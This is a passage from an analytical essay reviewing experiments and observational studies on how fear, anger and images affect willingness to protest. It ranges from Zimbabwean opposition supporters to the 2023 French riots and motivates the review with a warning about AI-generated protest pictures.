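This is the cleanest comparison of the two emotions, since the videos shared a subject and a style. But the videos also gave people different information. Someone who learns that a company escaped with a tiny fine may want stricter policies because of that fact, whether or not she is angry. Yet people who saw the videos about a fire started by a worn hook on a power line also believed more strongly in human-caused climate change. The worn hook is no evidence for that belief, so emotion seems a better explanation for this part of the result.

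Neither experiment measured protest. The main outcomes were policy views, and the willingness questions in the second were mostly about private habits, although they included support for a collective reduction in flying. The experiments support one step in the argument for anger, because people rarely protest for policies they don't want, but they don't examine why someone who wants a carbon tax might never attend a march for one.

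### What could reconcile the results

The findings probably disagree partly because the threats differ. Cruz Nichols, in work on Latino political participation, describes how Californian ballot proposals in the 1990s to cut services for undocumented immigrants led more Latinos to become citizens and take part in politics, which researchers call defensive or reactive mobilisation. People frightened by a proposal like this can do something about it, because it has a date, identifiable backers and an obvious way to oppose it. A video of a driver trapped in a burning forest gives viewers none of these, and Algan and colleagues detected no effect from the fear videos.

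A named culprit may matter even more, because it can change which emotion people feel. In the wildfire videos, the researchers produced anger largely by adding a company and a government to blame. This could help explain why the campaign prompt worked so well in Stokes and Aytaç's study. Several respondents were afraid of Donald Trump or of what he would do as president, and a frightening candidate is both a threat and someone to vote against. If this is right, it matters whether viewers of an AI-generated protest picture can tell who is to blame, and making the picture more frightening would not necessarily make that clearer.

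How demanding an action is should matter too, since appraisal theory predicts that fear puts people off demanding actions in particular. The evidence on this is mixed. *For Black women, hope about race relations predicts costlier political action* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study by Jamil Scott-Cummings and Kenicia Wright, who analysed 2016 and 2020 surveys of thousands of Black American women. They classed petitions, boycotts and political posts as less demanding ("low-cost"), and donations, volunteering and protests as more demanding ("high-cost").

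The theory links fear to easy political actions and anger to demanding ones, but the results fit it only in part. Fear and anger about race relations were both associated with easy actions, while hope was associated with demanding ones. For personal finances, anger was associated with demanding actions and fear with neither kind. For the 2016 election, anger was associated with easy actions and fear with demanding ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts. These correlations don't show that fear led anyone to protest, and the demanding actions included giving money as well as marching. The election result does count against the claim that fear is associated only with easy actions. Even the demanding actions carried modest risks compared with those in places such as Zimbabwe, where Lauren Young studied fear among people for whom dissent could be dangerous.

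Finally, people need a reason to think that acting will work. Webster and Albertson describe research by the political scientist Davin Phoenix, who found that Black Americans are less likely than white Americans to turn anger about politics into participation. He attributes the gap partly to resignation after a long history of injustice and partly to hostile reactions to Black people's anger. Anger that mobilises one audience may therefore mobilise another much less, so general findings about anger may not apply well to Black Lives Matter.

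Anger can also have different effects when people feel that nothing will work. PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* describes research around the 2024 American election on external efficacy, the belief that the political system responds to people like oneself. Anger was associated with support for violence mainly among voters who lacked that belief. Supporting violence in a survey is very different from taking part in a riot. But if unrest is the worry, a picture that angers already alienated people seems more dangerous than one that frightens them.

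## Fear where protest is dangerous

Americans rarely risk arrest by attending a campaign rally, so experiments about rallies show how fear affects people who would be in little danger if they went. In other countries, police may beat or jail people for joining a protest. The danger to each person depends partly on how many others turn up, because police who can arrest everyone in a crowd of thirty can't arrest three hundred thousand people.

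### Protest as a coordination problem

Social scientists call this a coordination problem: joining pays only if enough other people join too. Take a woman deciding whether to march against her government. Success would be worth 10 to her, failure would cost her 4, and staying at home is worth 0. The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions matter. If *p* is her estimate of the chance of success, then:

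value of joining = 10 × *p* − 4 × (1 − *p*)

Joining is worth more than zero when *p* is above 4/14, or about 29%. She thinks the chance is 35%, which makes joining worth 0.9, so she goes.

Fear could keep her at home even if the police and the other marchers haven't changed their plans. It could make her more pessimistic. If her estimate falls to 25%, joining is worth −0.5. Fear could also make her more averse to risk, so that the same loss weighs more heavily. If failure now feels like a loss of 8, she needs a chance of success above 8/18, or about 44%, so 35% is no longer enough.

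In this model, fear can also make her more likely to march, depending on what she is afraid of. If she fears what the government will do unless someone stops it, success becomes more valuable to her. Suppose it is now worth 20. She then needs only a 4/24 chance of success, about 17%, so she would march even with the lower estimate of 25%. But a picture of armoured officers seems more likely to make her fear the police, which would make her less likely to march.

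One person's fear can also change what other people do. Imagine five neighbours. Ana will march whatever happens, Ben will march if one other person does, Carla if two do, Dev if three do and Elif if four do. All five end up marching. Suppose a frightening picture makes Ben want two companions instead of one. He then stays at home, and so do Carla, Dev and Elif, because too few others are marching. If the picture had frightened Elif instead, the other four would still have marched. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described crowds in roughly this way in the 1970s. The average effect of a picture on people's willingness to march is therefore a poor guide to turnout, because so much depends on whose willingness changed.

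If a protest brings down a government, people who stayed at home benefit too. The value of 10 can therefore include only what the woman gains by taking part, such as pride or her friends' respect, plus whatever small difference her presence makes to the outcome. Nobody can measure that precisely, so although the example shows how fear could work, it can't predict the size of a crowd.

### An experiment with opposition supporters in Zimbabwe

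The best evidence that fear reduces dissent in a dangerous setting comes from Zimbabwe, where the ruling party has repeatedly used violence against its opponents since independence in 1980. In *The Psychology of State Repression* (*American Political Science Review*, 2019), the political scientist Lauren Young described an experiment with 671 opposition supporters. She randomly assigned some to an exercise that induced mild fear and others to a placebo exercise meant to leave their emotions unchanged.

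Young measured dissent by asking people what they would do in hypothetical situations, which measures willingness to act, and by recording behaviour, including whether they took a political wristband. Taking a wristband is a much smaller act than marching, but it still carries some risk in Zimbabwe because supporters of the ruling party may see it.

Fear significantly reduced dissent on both kinds of measure, and Young describes the reductions as large. This partly answers Dablander and colleagues' objection to relying on intentions, although Young didn't measure protest attendance.

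The frightened participants were also more pessimistic about the factors in a decision to dissent and more averse to risk, the same two changes that kept the woman in the example at home. This fits the coordination model well, but it doesn't prove that pessimism and risk aversion caused the fall in dissent. Fear might have changed people's beliefs and separately made them want to avoid anything political. To find out, a researcher would have to block one of these effects of fear and see whether dissent fell by less.

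Young's result is a problem for the warning about image generators. She suggests that fear may help unpopular autocrats keep large parts of the population from mobilising. If frightening AI-generated images had the same effect as her exercise, they would make a repressive government more secure, and a ruler might even want more of them to circulate before a planned march. But her participants did not see AI-generated images, and such images could also provoke anger.

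### A game about overthrowing a regime

Young and three colleagues later tried to block, one at a time, the routes by which fear might affect protest. In their experiment, *An Experimental Test of the Effects of Fear in a Coordination Game* (Aldama, Sambrano and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people each chose whether to mobilise against a regime, which fell only if both did.

The payoffs depend on the benefit if the regime falls (*R*), the cost of living under it if it survives (*c*), and the cost of mobilising (*θ*).

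- If both players mobilise, each gets *R* − *θ*.
- A player who mobilises alone gets −*θ*.
- A player who abstains gets −*c*.

With *R* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1, the payoffs are 0 for mobilising together, −1 for mobilising alone and −0.5 for abstaining. A person then does better by mobilising than by abstaining only if their partner is more than 50% likely to mobilise too.

In most rounds the players didn't know *θ*. Each received a private signal equal to the true cost plus random error, much as citizens might guess the danger of a protest from rumours and news reports. Economists call this a global game. In this version, a fully rational player should mobilise if the signal is below 1 and abstain if it is above 1. The researchers expected frightened players to need a lower signal before mobilising.

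The 432 participants, mostly undergraduates at two American universities, were split across 32 sessions. They first watched a relaxing video, gave a saliva sample and played five practice rounds. Participants in some sessions then watched seven minutes of a horror film, while the others watched a video of the same length about the solar system. Each person then played 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. The horror group also heard a sudden loud noise in three of the rounds. Participants were paid according to three randomly chosen rounds and earned about $16 on average.

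The 15 rounds consisted of five of each of these kinds:

- In the standard rounds, people played with another person and saw only the imprecise signal.
- In the computer rounds, they played with a program that always used the best strategy, so they had no reason to worry that a frightened partner would back out.
- In the full-information rounds, they played with a person but saw the true cost of mobilising, which left no room for pessimism about it.

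If fear worked mainly by making people doubt their partners, its effect should have been smaller in the computer rounds. The researchers also varied the stakes to test for risk aversion. In their illustration, a risk-averse player's cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.98 at the lowest stakes but to 0.72 at the highest, so if fear worked through risk aversion, frightened players should have held back most at the highest stakes.

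Fear had no detectable effect on mobilising in any of the three kinds of round, so the experiment does not confirm the mechanism suggested by Young's earlier work. Everyone in a session had watched the same video and knew that the others had too, so people who had just watched the horror film had reason to expect a nervous partner. This should have made an effect easier to find.

The exception was in the full-information rounds, where higher stakes made frightened people more likely to mobilise. Aldama and colleagues suggest a "nothing-to-lose" effect, in which fear makes life under the regime seem about as bad as a failed attempt to overthrow it. The woman in the march example would then lose almost nothing if the march failed, so she would need only a very small chance of success to join. The idea is plausible, but the result could easily be chance, because it was one exception among several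 comparisons and contradicted the researchers' prediction about risk aversion.

Weak fear may explain the overall result. People who saw the horror film rated their fear about half a point higher on a four-point scale, but their saliva did not contain clearly more of an enzyme that rises with stress. The saliva test is weak evidence, however, because it covered only 298 people and could have detected only an effect about twice as large as the one observed. The players seemed to understand the game, since they mobilised less often when the signal indicated a higher cost.

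The researchers think the context is a better explanation. When someone is deciding whether to march, fear of the police is integral to the decision, while fear from a horror film is incidental, meaning unrelated to it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they cite Young's experiment in Zimbabwe as evidence that incidental fear can also reduce dissent, though by less than integral fear does.

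The difference in stakes looks more important. The students chose between "Action A" and "Action B" for a few dollars. An opposition supporter in Zimbabwe who feels afraid may remember beatings and arrests, so fear could have more influence on the decision to protest. The student experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because the researchers assigned whole sessions to one video or the other and were therefore comparing 32 groups rather than 432 independent people.

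I'd put more weight on the Zimbabwean result for places where protest is dangerous, because it came from people who face the real decision.

 The reason the effect occurred there is still unclear.

### When repression brings people out

When governments frighten protesters, protest sometimes grows. In late May 2013, a small group camped in Istanbul's Gezi Park to stop a building project. Police drove them out with tear gas, and within days demonstrations spread across Turkey. This was a backlash protest, meaning a protest set off by the repression of an earlier one. The 2023 riots in France also followed police violence, but they don't fit this definition because police had shot a teenager at a traffic stop, not at a protest.

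In *Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?*, Aytaç, Schiumerini and Stokes (2018) compared two explanations for why a crackdown can bring bystanders out to protest. According to theories based on information, the crackdown changes what people believe about the government or the protest's chance of success. For example, people who see a government gas campers may decide that it is worse than they thought and that removing it is more valuable. According to social-psychological theories, bystanders join because the crackdown provokes a moral and emotional reaction in them.

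Aytaç and Stokes also ran the American survey in which fear prompts raised willingness to act. They and Schiumerini ran a survey experiment in Istanbul about the Gezi protests, and the evidence favoured emotion over information. They suggest that information may matter less where people already know a lot about their government, and where politics is so polarised that few are likely to change sides.

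This survey experiment recorded only what people said, so it helps explain why people might join a backlash protest but doesn't show how many would. Gezi is also famous because the backlash happened, and studying only famous uprisings leaves out crackdowns after which people stopped protesting.

The Istanbul result is compatible with Young's because she induced fear by itself, while a real crackdown can provoke fear and outrage at the same time. Her experiment is therefore better evidence than the Istanbul study about fear, but weaker evidence about repression.

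### Fear and outrage in the same activists

*Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, 2026) measured both emotions in a survey of British climate activists. It analysed answers from 1,375 subscribers to the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a movement known for disruptive protest. About 13% had been arrested and 34% reported surveillance. The researchers asked how willing respondents were to take lawful action, such as joining an approved march, and to break rules, for instance by blocking a road.

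They used regression to estimate how each emotion was related to willingness, holding the other emotions, past participation and several beliefs constant. Each coefficient below is the change in willingness, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the emotion.

| Emotion about repression | Lawful action | Rule-breaking action |
|---|---|---|
| Anger or outrage | 0.17 | 0.09 |
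| Contempt | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.12 |
| Fear | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.10 |

Fear was associated with less willingness to break rules but made no detectable difference to lawful action. This roughly fits appraisal theory, since blocking a road carries a much higher risk of arrest than joining an approved march.

People who expected more repression reported more fear, anger and contempt, each by 0.22 to 0.26 standard deviations. Multiplying these figures by those in the table gives rough estimates for rule-breaking. Anger and contempt together add about 0.05 standard deviations and fear subtracts about 0.02, so the net increase is very small. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues found no significant overall relationship between expecting repression and willingness to take either kind of action.

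Having experienced repression was a much stronger predictor of willingness to break rules, with a coefficient of 0.30. People who had experienced it were also slightly less afraid. Perhaps people who have been arrested find it less terrible than they imagined, but people who scare easily are also less likely to get arrested. The adjustment for past participation may not solve this problem, because someone who has blocked roads differs from someone who has attended the same number of approved marches.

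The galvanising effect may be weaker than it looks in this sample. The researchers invited 160,103 mailing-list subscribers, and the analysis included fewer than 1% of them. Anyone the arrests had frightened into leaving the list received no invitation. The median age was 63, and many respondents were retired and had no job to lose. Among the younger activists, those who had experienced repression were less willing to take lawful action.

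The researchers left violence out of the study, so it doesn't show whether repression makes political instability more likely.

### What decides between outrage and fear

Outrage can be added to the coordination model as a reward for joining that doesn't depend on winning. A furious person may want to stand up to the police even if the protest fails, and may feel ashamed of staying at home. If *g* is the value of that reward, then:

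value of joining = 10 × *p* − loss × (1 − *p*) + *g*

For the woman in the example, a crackdown might lower her estimate of the chance of success to 25% and make the loss feel like 8. Without outrage, joining would then be worth −3.5 to her, so she would march only if her outrage were worth more than 3.5.

So the severity of the repression matters. If failure means a loss of 40 instead of 8, her outrage has to be worth more than 27.5. Tear gas may make bystanders angry enough to come out, while the prospect of soldiers shooting into the crowd keeps the same people at home. But worse violence also causes more outrage, and the model doesn't determine whether the outrage or the expected loss will grow faster. This may be one reason studies of repression disagree so often.

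People are also more likely to protest if they know that others are outraged. Someone who sees her neighbours arguing with the police has reason to expect a larger turnout, which makes marching more attractive even if she is still afraid. Anger that people keep to themselves has less effect, because each person may assume that everyone else is too scared to go.

Finally, for a frightening picture to mobilise people, they have to blame the authorities, and the picture won't always lead them to. If an image generator adds smoke, darkness and weapons to make a scene more frightening, it could make marching look more dangerous without giving viewers much more to be outraged about.

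## Experiments that show people images and measure willingness to act

Most of the experiments on fear described so far used writing tasks, survey prompts or films, whereas the warning about image generators concerns pictures. A frightening picture also shows viewers who is hurt, who might be responsible and what a protest looks like. Several researchers have shown people political pictures and then asked what they would do, though not all of them measured fear.

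### Frightening advertisements before an election

For *Striking a Responsive Chord* (2005), Brader changed the pictures and music in campaign advertisements but kept the words the same. He ran the experiment in Massachusetts during the ten weeks before the 1998 Democratic primary for governor. The participants thought the study was about what people learn from television news. They watched half of a local news programme, with one advertisement in the break, and then answered questions about the news and the election.

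To test fear, Brader used a negative script about problems such as crime and drugs. Some people heard it with ordinary pictures of local communities and government buildings and no music. Others heard it with grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use and tense, discordant music. To test enthusiasm, he used a positive script with either the same ordinary pictures or colourful pictures of children set to uplifting music. The fear comparison had 118 people and the enthusiasm comparison had 116.

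The figures below show how much the emotional pictures and music changed each outcome. An asterisk marks the differences that Brader reports as statistically significant.

| Outcome | Fear | Enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the campaign (scale from 0 to 1) | −0.02 | +0.10* |
| Said they would definitely vote | +8 points | +29 points* |
| Remembered a news story related to the advertisement | +21 points* | −13 points |
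| Kept the same preference between candidates | −8 points | +16 points* |
| Came round to the candidate advertised | +26 points* | −10 points |

The frightened viewers paid more attention to related news, which Brader calls vigilance, and were much easier to persuade. They also relied less on their earlier preference and more on their views of the candidates' qualities and handling of issues. These results fit affective intelligence theory, in which fear interrupts habits. They also suggest that frightening pictures could affect politics by changing whom people support, even if they don't make people more willing to act.

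However, the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of fear on participation. The 8-point rise in voting intentions has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 13-point fall to a 29-point rise. The difference between the 8 points for fear and the 29 for enthusiasm could also be due to chance. The two comparisons also used different scripts.

The frightening version didn't make participants very anxious either. Average anxiety ratings rose from 0.56 to 1.00. This difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the pictures and music could not have reduced anxiety. Participants gave these ratings from memory at the end of the session.

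Brader always changed the music and the pictures together, so either could have caused the results. Saying you will vote is also very different from saying you will protest.

### German students and sixteen emotions

Geise, Panke and Heck (2025), in *From news images to action*, used photographs of protests and asked about protest as well as voting. The 143 participants, all students at a German university, each read four news articles on a screen, covering social inequality, education, peacekeeping and animal rights. Each article combined neutral text with one press photograph. Each student saw two photographs of protests and two of grievances such as factory farming or poverty in old age.

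An eye tracker measured how long the students looked at each photograph. The students then rated how strongly the photograph had made them feel each of 16 emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Before and after reading, the students also rated their willingness to take part in 19 kinds of political activity on each topic. These ranged from following the news and liking a post to attending a demonstration, striking and joining a militant protest. For each topic, Geise and colleagues averaged the 19 ratings and subtracted the average before reading from the average after. With four topics per student, this gave them 572 changes to analyse.

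The group's average score rose by only 0.006 points on a five-point scale after participants saw the articles and photographs. Individual changes ranged from −2.8 to +2.3 points, and the rest of the analysis is about whose scores rose and whose fell.

Willingness rose more among students who felt more fascinated, interested, sad, angry, disgusted, ashamed, guilty or touched. It fell among those who were bored. The other seven emotions, including fear, had no significant effect, though the estimate for fear was positive.

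This doesn't show that fear matters less than anger, because Geise and colleagues put each emotion in a separate model and did not test whether the effects differed. If students felt both angry and afraid, some of the effect attributed to anger could have come from fear. The photographs also frightened people only mildly, with an average fear rating somewhere between 1.6 and 2.4 out of 5.

Testing 16 emotions separately makes false positives more likely. Even if none of them had any effect, about one in 20 tests would come out significant, or roughly one of the 16. Nine were significant, which is far too many to dismiss as false positives. But most of the negative emotions rose and fell together, so the results for sadness, anger, disgust, shame and guilt may be a single finding about being upset.

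#### How long people looked

Geise and colleagues found that people who looked longer at a photograph were more willing to act when it evoked mainly positive emotions. Longer viewing had no significant effect when the photograph evoked mainly negative emotions, although the researchers had expected it to raise willingness in those cases.

The paper reports an increase of 0.039 points per extra millisecond, which can't be right. At that rate, looking for another tenth of a second would add 3.9 points, nearly the full range of the 1-to-5 scale. The paper gives viewing times in seconds, so the figure is almost certainly 0.039 points per second. The average look lasted 5.3 seconds, which would correspond to about 0.2 points.

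The effect of viewing time also depended on how interested students were in politics. In simplified form, the model is:

change in willingness = *a* + (*b* + *g* × interest) × seconds + other terms

Suppose, using invented values, that *b* is −0.03 and *g* is 0.01, with interest on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra second of viewing would then raise willingness by 0.02 points for the most interested students, lower it by 0.02 points for the least interested and make no difference to those at the midpoint. Geise and colleagues found this kind of reversal. For highly interested students, they report an increase of 0.037 points, which they again give "per millisecond" but presumably mean per second. For students with little interest, longer viewing went with lower willingness.

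If that result holds more widely, a striking protest picture could slightly widen the gap in willingness to act between people who already follow politics and people who don't, but it would do little to mobilise an indifferent public.

#### What the design can support

The study had no control group that read the same articles without photographs. Geise and colleagues argue that measuring willingness to act before and after allows causal conclusions. At best, that argument applies to the average change, which was practically zero.

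The researchers did not assign emotions or viewing time, so the results about them are closer to those of an observational study. A student who cares about animals may look longer at a photograph of a factory farm, feel more upset by it and, after reading about the subject for several minutes, report more willingness to act. Her concern for animals could explain all three. Even without the photograph, the article might have reminded her of things she had been meaning to do.

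The student sample is another limitation. Geise and colleagues chose students partly because they expected them to be keen on protest, but note that students are also well educated and used to judging media critically. Other people might react more strongly to the pictures, or care less about the causes.

The paper's conclusion also makes claims that its results don't support. It recommends that political communicators evoke positive emotions, including pleasure, joy, satisfaction and affection, but none of those four had a significant effect. It also says that mobilisation was not associated with negative emotions such as anger, shame and sadness, although the results section links all three to greater willingness to act.

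An earlier paper from the same project makes the finding about positive emotions seem less certain. *Still images—Moving people?* (Panke, Geise and Heck, 2021) also had 143 participants who each saw four protest images, but it classified the images themselves as positive or negative. Looking longer at negative images raised willingness to act, while looking longer at positive ones did not.

Both results could be true, because a grim photograph of an old woman collecting bottles might leave viewers mainly interested and touched, and so count as negative in the first paper but positive in the second. But if the conclusion reverses when researchers sort the pictures differently, neither result is a safe basis for predicting the effect of gloomy AI-generated images. In both papers, longer viewing raises willingness to act most among people with a strong interest in politics.

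### Pictures compared with words

In *The Potential of Twitter Images for Galvanizing Citizens to Collective Action*, Baş and Grabe randomly assigned 208 white American undergraduates to six groups, each shown a different kind of tweet about Black Lives Matter. The tweets contained either a picture or text, and were anger-evoking, neutral or "efficacy-eliciting", meaning that they encouraged people to believe that protesters could succeed together. Each student saw four tweets of one kind.

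The anger pictures mostly showed victims of police violence, with bloody faces or lying on the ground. The efficacy pictures showed groups marching or occupying parts of a city. Afterwards, the students answered three questions about their willingness to act, including whether they would join a demonstration against police brutality.

Pictures had no advantage over text. Average willingness to act was 3.42 on a five-point scale for text and 3.24 for pictures, a difference that just missed significance. Judging from the figures reported with it, that test seems to include about 280 people rather than 208. Angry and efficacy tweets did no better than neutral ones.

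The lack of a significant effect from anger is surprising because the pictures did make students much angrier. Those who saw the angry pictures were about two standard deviations angrier than those who saw the neutral ones, a very large difference for this kind of research. But their average willingness to act was 3.37, compared with 3.15 in the neutral group, and that difference was not significant.

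Baş and Grabe's analysis may have hidden part of any effect the pictures had. They adjusted for how important students thought police brutality was and for their attitudes to protest, but they asked about both after showing the tweets. If an angry picture makes a student take police brutality more seriously, and that makes her more willing to march, adjusting for her new opinion removes some of the picture's effect. This could matter because perceived importance was by far the strongest predictor of willingness in the study.

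Pictures and words differed most clearly in the efficacy tweets. Students who read about people protesting together averaged 3.47, while those who saw pictures of it averaged 3.00. Perhaps readers imagined a larger or friendlier crowd than the photographs showed. The pictures also had only a hashtag as a caption, so viewers had to work out what was happening.

Men were more willing than women to act after seeing angry pictures, but the sample had only 53 men, about nine in each group. Baş and Grabe had not set out to test for this difference, and it needs to be checked in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

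The researchers suggest that the angry tweets may also have frightened people, and that the fear may have cancelled out the anger. This is a guess, because they did not measure fear. It would explain the result, since a photograph of someone bleeding after an encounter with the police shows what can happen to protesters, but so would indifference to the movement.

### Photographs of victims and militants

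Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2015), in *A Clearer Picture*, found that the choice of photograph affected people's intentions to act. They recruited 1,082 American adults and used news about the conflict in the Central African Republic, which few of them knew much about. One photograph showed victims of the conflict and the other armed militants. Some people saw only a photograph, for ten seconds, while others read an article with or without one. The researchers asked how likely people were to discuss the conflict, donate money, sign a petition and protest, and averaged the four answers.

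Among participants who saw only a photograph, those shown the victims averaged 3.16 on a seven-point scale and those shown the militants averaged 2.75, a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations (*d*).

Powell's team compared two photographs with each other and had no group that saw nothing, although Geise and colleagues cite the study as showing that news photographs increased people's commitment to acts such as petitions and protest. Other groups read only text. Averaged across the different versions, willingness was 2.95 after a photograph and 2.94 after an article. Photographs therefore gave no advantage over text on average, but willingness depended on which photograph people saw.

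The experiment also can't isolate the effect on protest, because its measure averaged protest with three other actions. When a photograph appeared with an article, as it normally would in the news, the difference between the two photographs was significant only for donating.

#### When fear helps but the frightening picture doesn't

Powell and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference in willingness between the photographs each emotion accounted for. Among people who saw only a photograph, the one of militants raised fear by 0.65 points compared with the one of victims, and each extra point of fear was associated with 0.15 points more willingness. The estimated increase in willingness through fear was therefore about 0.10 points (0.65 × 0.15).

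The militants also evoked 1.31 points less sympathy, and each point of sympathy went with 0.35 points more willingness. That gives a decrease of about 0.46. Anger made little difference here, so the overall result was:

0.10 (more fear) − 0.46 (less sympathy) − 0.02 (less anger) ≈ −0.38

Frightened people were slightly more willing to act, but the more frightening photograph left people less willing overall. Baş and Grabe summarise the study by saying that people who saw the militants reported more fear and stronger intentions to act. These people did report more fear, but those who saw the militants alone had weaker intentions than those who saw the victims.

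Making an AI-generated image more frightening usually changes what it shows. For example, a generator asked for "police at an evening protest" might show a line of armoured officers and leave out a marcher who has fallen over. That image may evoke more fear but less sympathy, and the loss of sympathy could affect viewers' willingness to act more than the added fear does.

These numbers have two limitations. The researchers randomly assigned the photographs but not the emotions, so, as they acknowledge, they could not show that fear or sympathy changed anyone's intentions. The participants were also Americans looking at photographs of militants in a distant country, and were in no danger themselves.

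#### Adding a photograph to a story

A 2021 study of environmental justice by H. Lu (not the Lu who analysed protest tweets with Peng) tested the effect of adding a photograph more directly. According to Geise and colleagues, one group saw a portrayal of victims with a photograph and another saw one without. The photograph produced more compassion, distress and moral outrage. Portrayals that evoked more of these emotions also led to stronger intentions to take collective action.

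The result supports the idea that pictures can make people more willing to act by making them care about someone. It provides little evidence about fear, because distress at another person's suffering differs from feeling threatened. A picture of a victim also gives viewers someone to help, which a generally menacing picture may not.

More vivid material doesn't always make people more willing to act, however. In *Video Killed the News Article?* (Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2018), people who read articles about the European refugee crisis had stronger intentions to help refugees than people who watched matched videos. The researchers attribute this to readers processing the story more deeply. According to NewsLab, the sample was 923 Dutch adults, and articles had a stronger effect than videos whether the story presented refugees as victims, intruders or a threat.

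### Anger and enthusiasm in party chat groups

All these studies relied on what people said they would do. Lauren Young, who found that fear reduced dissent among Zimbabwean opposition supporters, also worked on an experiment that recorded behaviour. Transform Zimbabwe, an opposition party, ran it in early 2015 in its supporters' WhatsApp groups. The experiment measured activity in those groups, which is closest to online engagement, although sending political messages can carry some risk in Zimbabwe.

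The party randomly assigned groups to receive appeals designed to evoke either anger or enthusiasm, in two rounds two weeks apart. The second round reached 929 supporters in 85 groups. The anger and enthusiasm appeals used different images and music and slightly different wording.

The second-round videos were about a grandmother seeking treatment for her sick granddaughter. In the angry version, the rural clinic has no medicine, their truck breaks down in a pothole, and at the hospital they lose their place to a man who bribes the nurse. In the enthusiastic version, set in a future Zimbabwe, a nurse treats the girl, who comes home healthy.

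Over the next 24 hours, groups that received the angry appeal scored almost 0.4 standard deviations higher on an activity index combining messages, participants, party slogans and party symbols. On average, each group sent about two more messages and had 0.6 more people taking part. The party also tracked donations, which are unusual in Zimbabwean politics, but fewer than 20 people gave money, too few to test whether the appeal also encouraged this larger contribution.

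The experiment did not test the effects of fear. None of the appeals was designed to frighten participants, and the people who coded the replies found no significant increase in expressions of fear after the angry appeal.

Anger may not account for the whole difference, because the angry appeal also drew more enthusiastic replies. The storylines differed too, so a supporter may have written more after the angry video simply because she had her own story about potholes.

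The supporters had already joined a party's chat group, which may help explain why anger worked better on them than on the white American students. An angry picture may be more effective with people who already agree with a cause and have an easy way to respond.

### How the experiments compare

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see either a frightening picture or a less frightening version of the same scene, then measured willingness to protest as a separate outcome. Brader's experiment came closest in its use of frightening material, but it measured interest and voting intentions. Geise and colleagues asked about demonstrations but did not assign anyone to a more frightening picture.

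| Experiment | Images | Emotion | Outcome | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brader, fear | Violence and drug use, with tense music | Fear | Intention to vote | 118 Massachusetts adults | No detectable effect |
| Brader, enthusiasm | Children, with uplifting music | Enthusiasm | Intention to vote | 116 Massachusetts adults | 29 points higher |
| Geise and colleagues | News photographs of protests and grievances | 16 emotions that viewers reported | Change in willingness across 19 activities | 143 German students | Higher with eight emotions, but not fear |
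| Baş and Grabe | Tweets about Black Lives Matter | Anger; belief in collective success | Willingness to act against police brutality | 208 white American students | No advantage for pictures or anger |
| Powell and colleagues | Victims or militants, without text | Sympathy, fear and anger | Average of four intentions, including protest | 230 of the 1,082 American adults | Higher after seeing victims |
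| H. Lu | Portrayals of victims, with or without a photograph | Compassion, distress and moral outrage | Willingness to take collective action | People shown one of the portrayals | Higher when portrayals evoked more of these emotions |
| Transform Zimbabwe | Images and videos about public services | Anger or enthusiasm | Online engagement in party chat groups | 929 opposition supporters | Higher after anger; fear not tested |

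## Whether fearful images bring people onto the streets

None of those experiments measured protest attendance. The evidence on turnout comes from observational studies, and the most ambitious of them is about the French riots of summer 2023.

On 27 June 2023, a police officer in Nanterre, just outside Paris, shot and killed 17-year-old Nahel Merzouk at a traffic stop. The police first reported that Merzouk had driven at the officer. Within hours, two videos contradicting this account had spread online. Riots began that evening, reached towns across France over the next few days, and had ended by 5 July.

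*The age of content*, a preliminary draft by the economists Casanueva-Artís, Méon and Stephan (2025), examines whether the unrest spread between towns through Instagram, and which kinds of posts helped or hindered it. The researchers used an AI model to pick out protests and riots over the killing from ACLED's records, and found 537 events in 305 municipalities between 27 June and 3 July. They combined these events with more than 50,000 Instagram interactions between users whose towns they could identify. The results were similar when they used the newspaper Le Monde's list, which has 495 events in 311 municipalities.

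### Tracing exposure through football fans

Riots and pictures of riots appear together for an obvious reason, which is that people photograph riots. *Studying riots through the lens of social media* (2025) even relies on this, using a computer vision model to find riot scenes in located footage and map where the 2023 riots took place. Casanueva-Artís, Méon and Stephan therefore needed a measure of online contact between towns that the riots could not have affected. They built one from comments that people had written before the shooting:

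1. They started with 49 players from the French men's national football team and collected the players' Instagram posts from the previous two months, with up to 50 comments on each.
2. They collected the commenters' own posts from the same two months, found the people who had commented on those, and repeated this twice more. They then dropped the footballers, which left a network of ordinary users.
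3. They assigned users to towns from location tags, profile texts and postcodes.
4. For each pair of towns, they counted the comments that people in the first had written on posts from the second.
5. They subtracted the number of comments they would expect from the towns' populations, the distance between them, and how much each town comments or attracts comments in general.
6. For each town and day, they added up the remaining links to every town that had had an event the day before.

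In simplified form:

exposure today = sum over all other towns of (comments above the expected number × event yesterday)

Here "event yesterday" is 1 if the other town had a protest or riot the day before and 0 if it didn't. Suppose people in one town wrote 12 more comments than expected on posts from Lille, 5 more on posts from Lyon and 2 fewer on posts from Nantes. If Lille and Nantes had riots yesterday and Lyon didn't, the town's exposure today is 12 − 2, or 10.

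The researchers chose footballers because many of their followers are young men from poorer areas, the group most involved in the riots. Comments made in May about football were also unrelated to the shooting in June. Four of the players, including Kylian Mbappé, later spoke publicly about Merzouk's death, so some of their followers might have been unusually political, but leaving out those four players made little difference to the results.

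The researchers then estimated this model:

events = *b* × exposure + *c* × the town's earlier events + town effect + day effect

The town and day effects are called fixed effects. The town effect removes whatever stayed constant in a town that week, such as its poverty, age profile or history with the police. The day effect removes whatever affected all towns equally on one day, such as a presidential speech. The researchers could then test whether a town had more events than usual just after an event in the towns its people followed online. In stricter versions, they used a separate day effect for each region or department, so that local news or weather could not explain the result either.

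### How far the baseline result can be trusted

Each extra unit of exposure (one earlier comment above the expected number) was associated with about 0.00013 more events in a town the next day, an increase of about 6% over the average of 0.0022. Across 100,000 towns with average risk, one extra unit in each would correspond to about 233 events in a day instead of 220.

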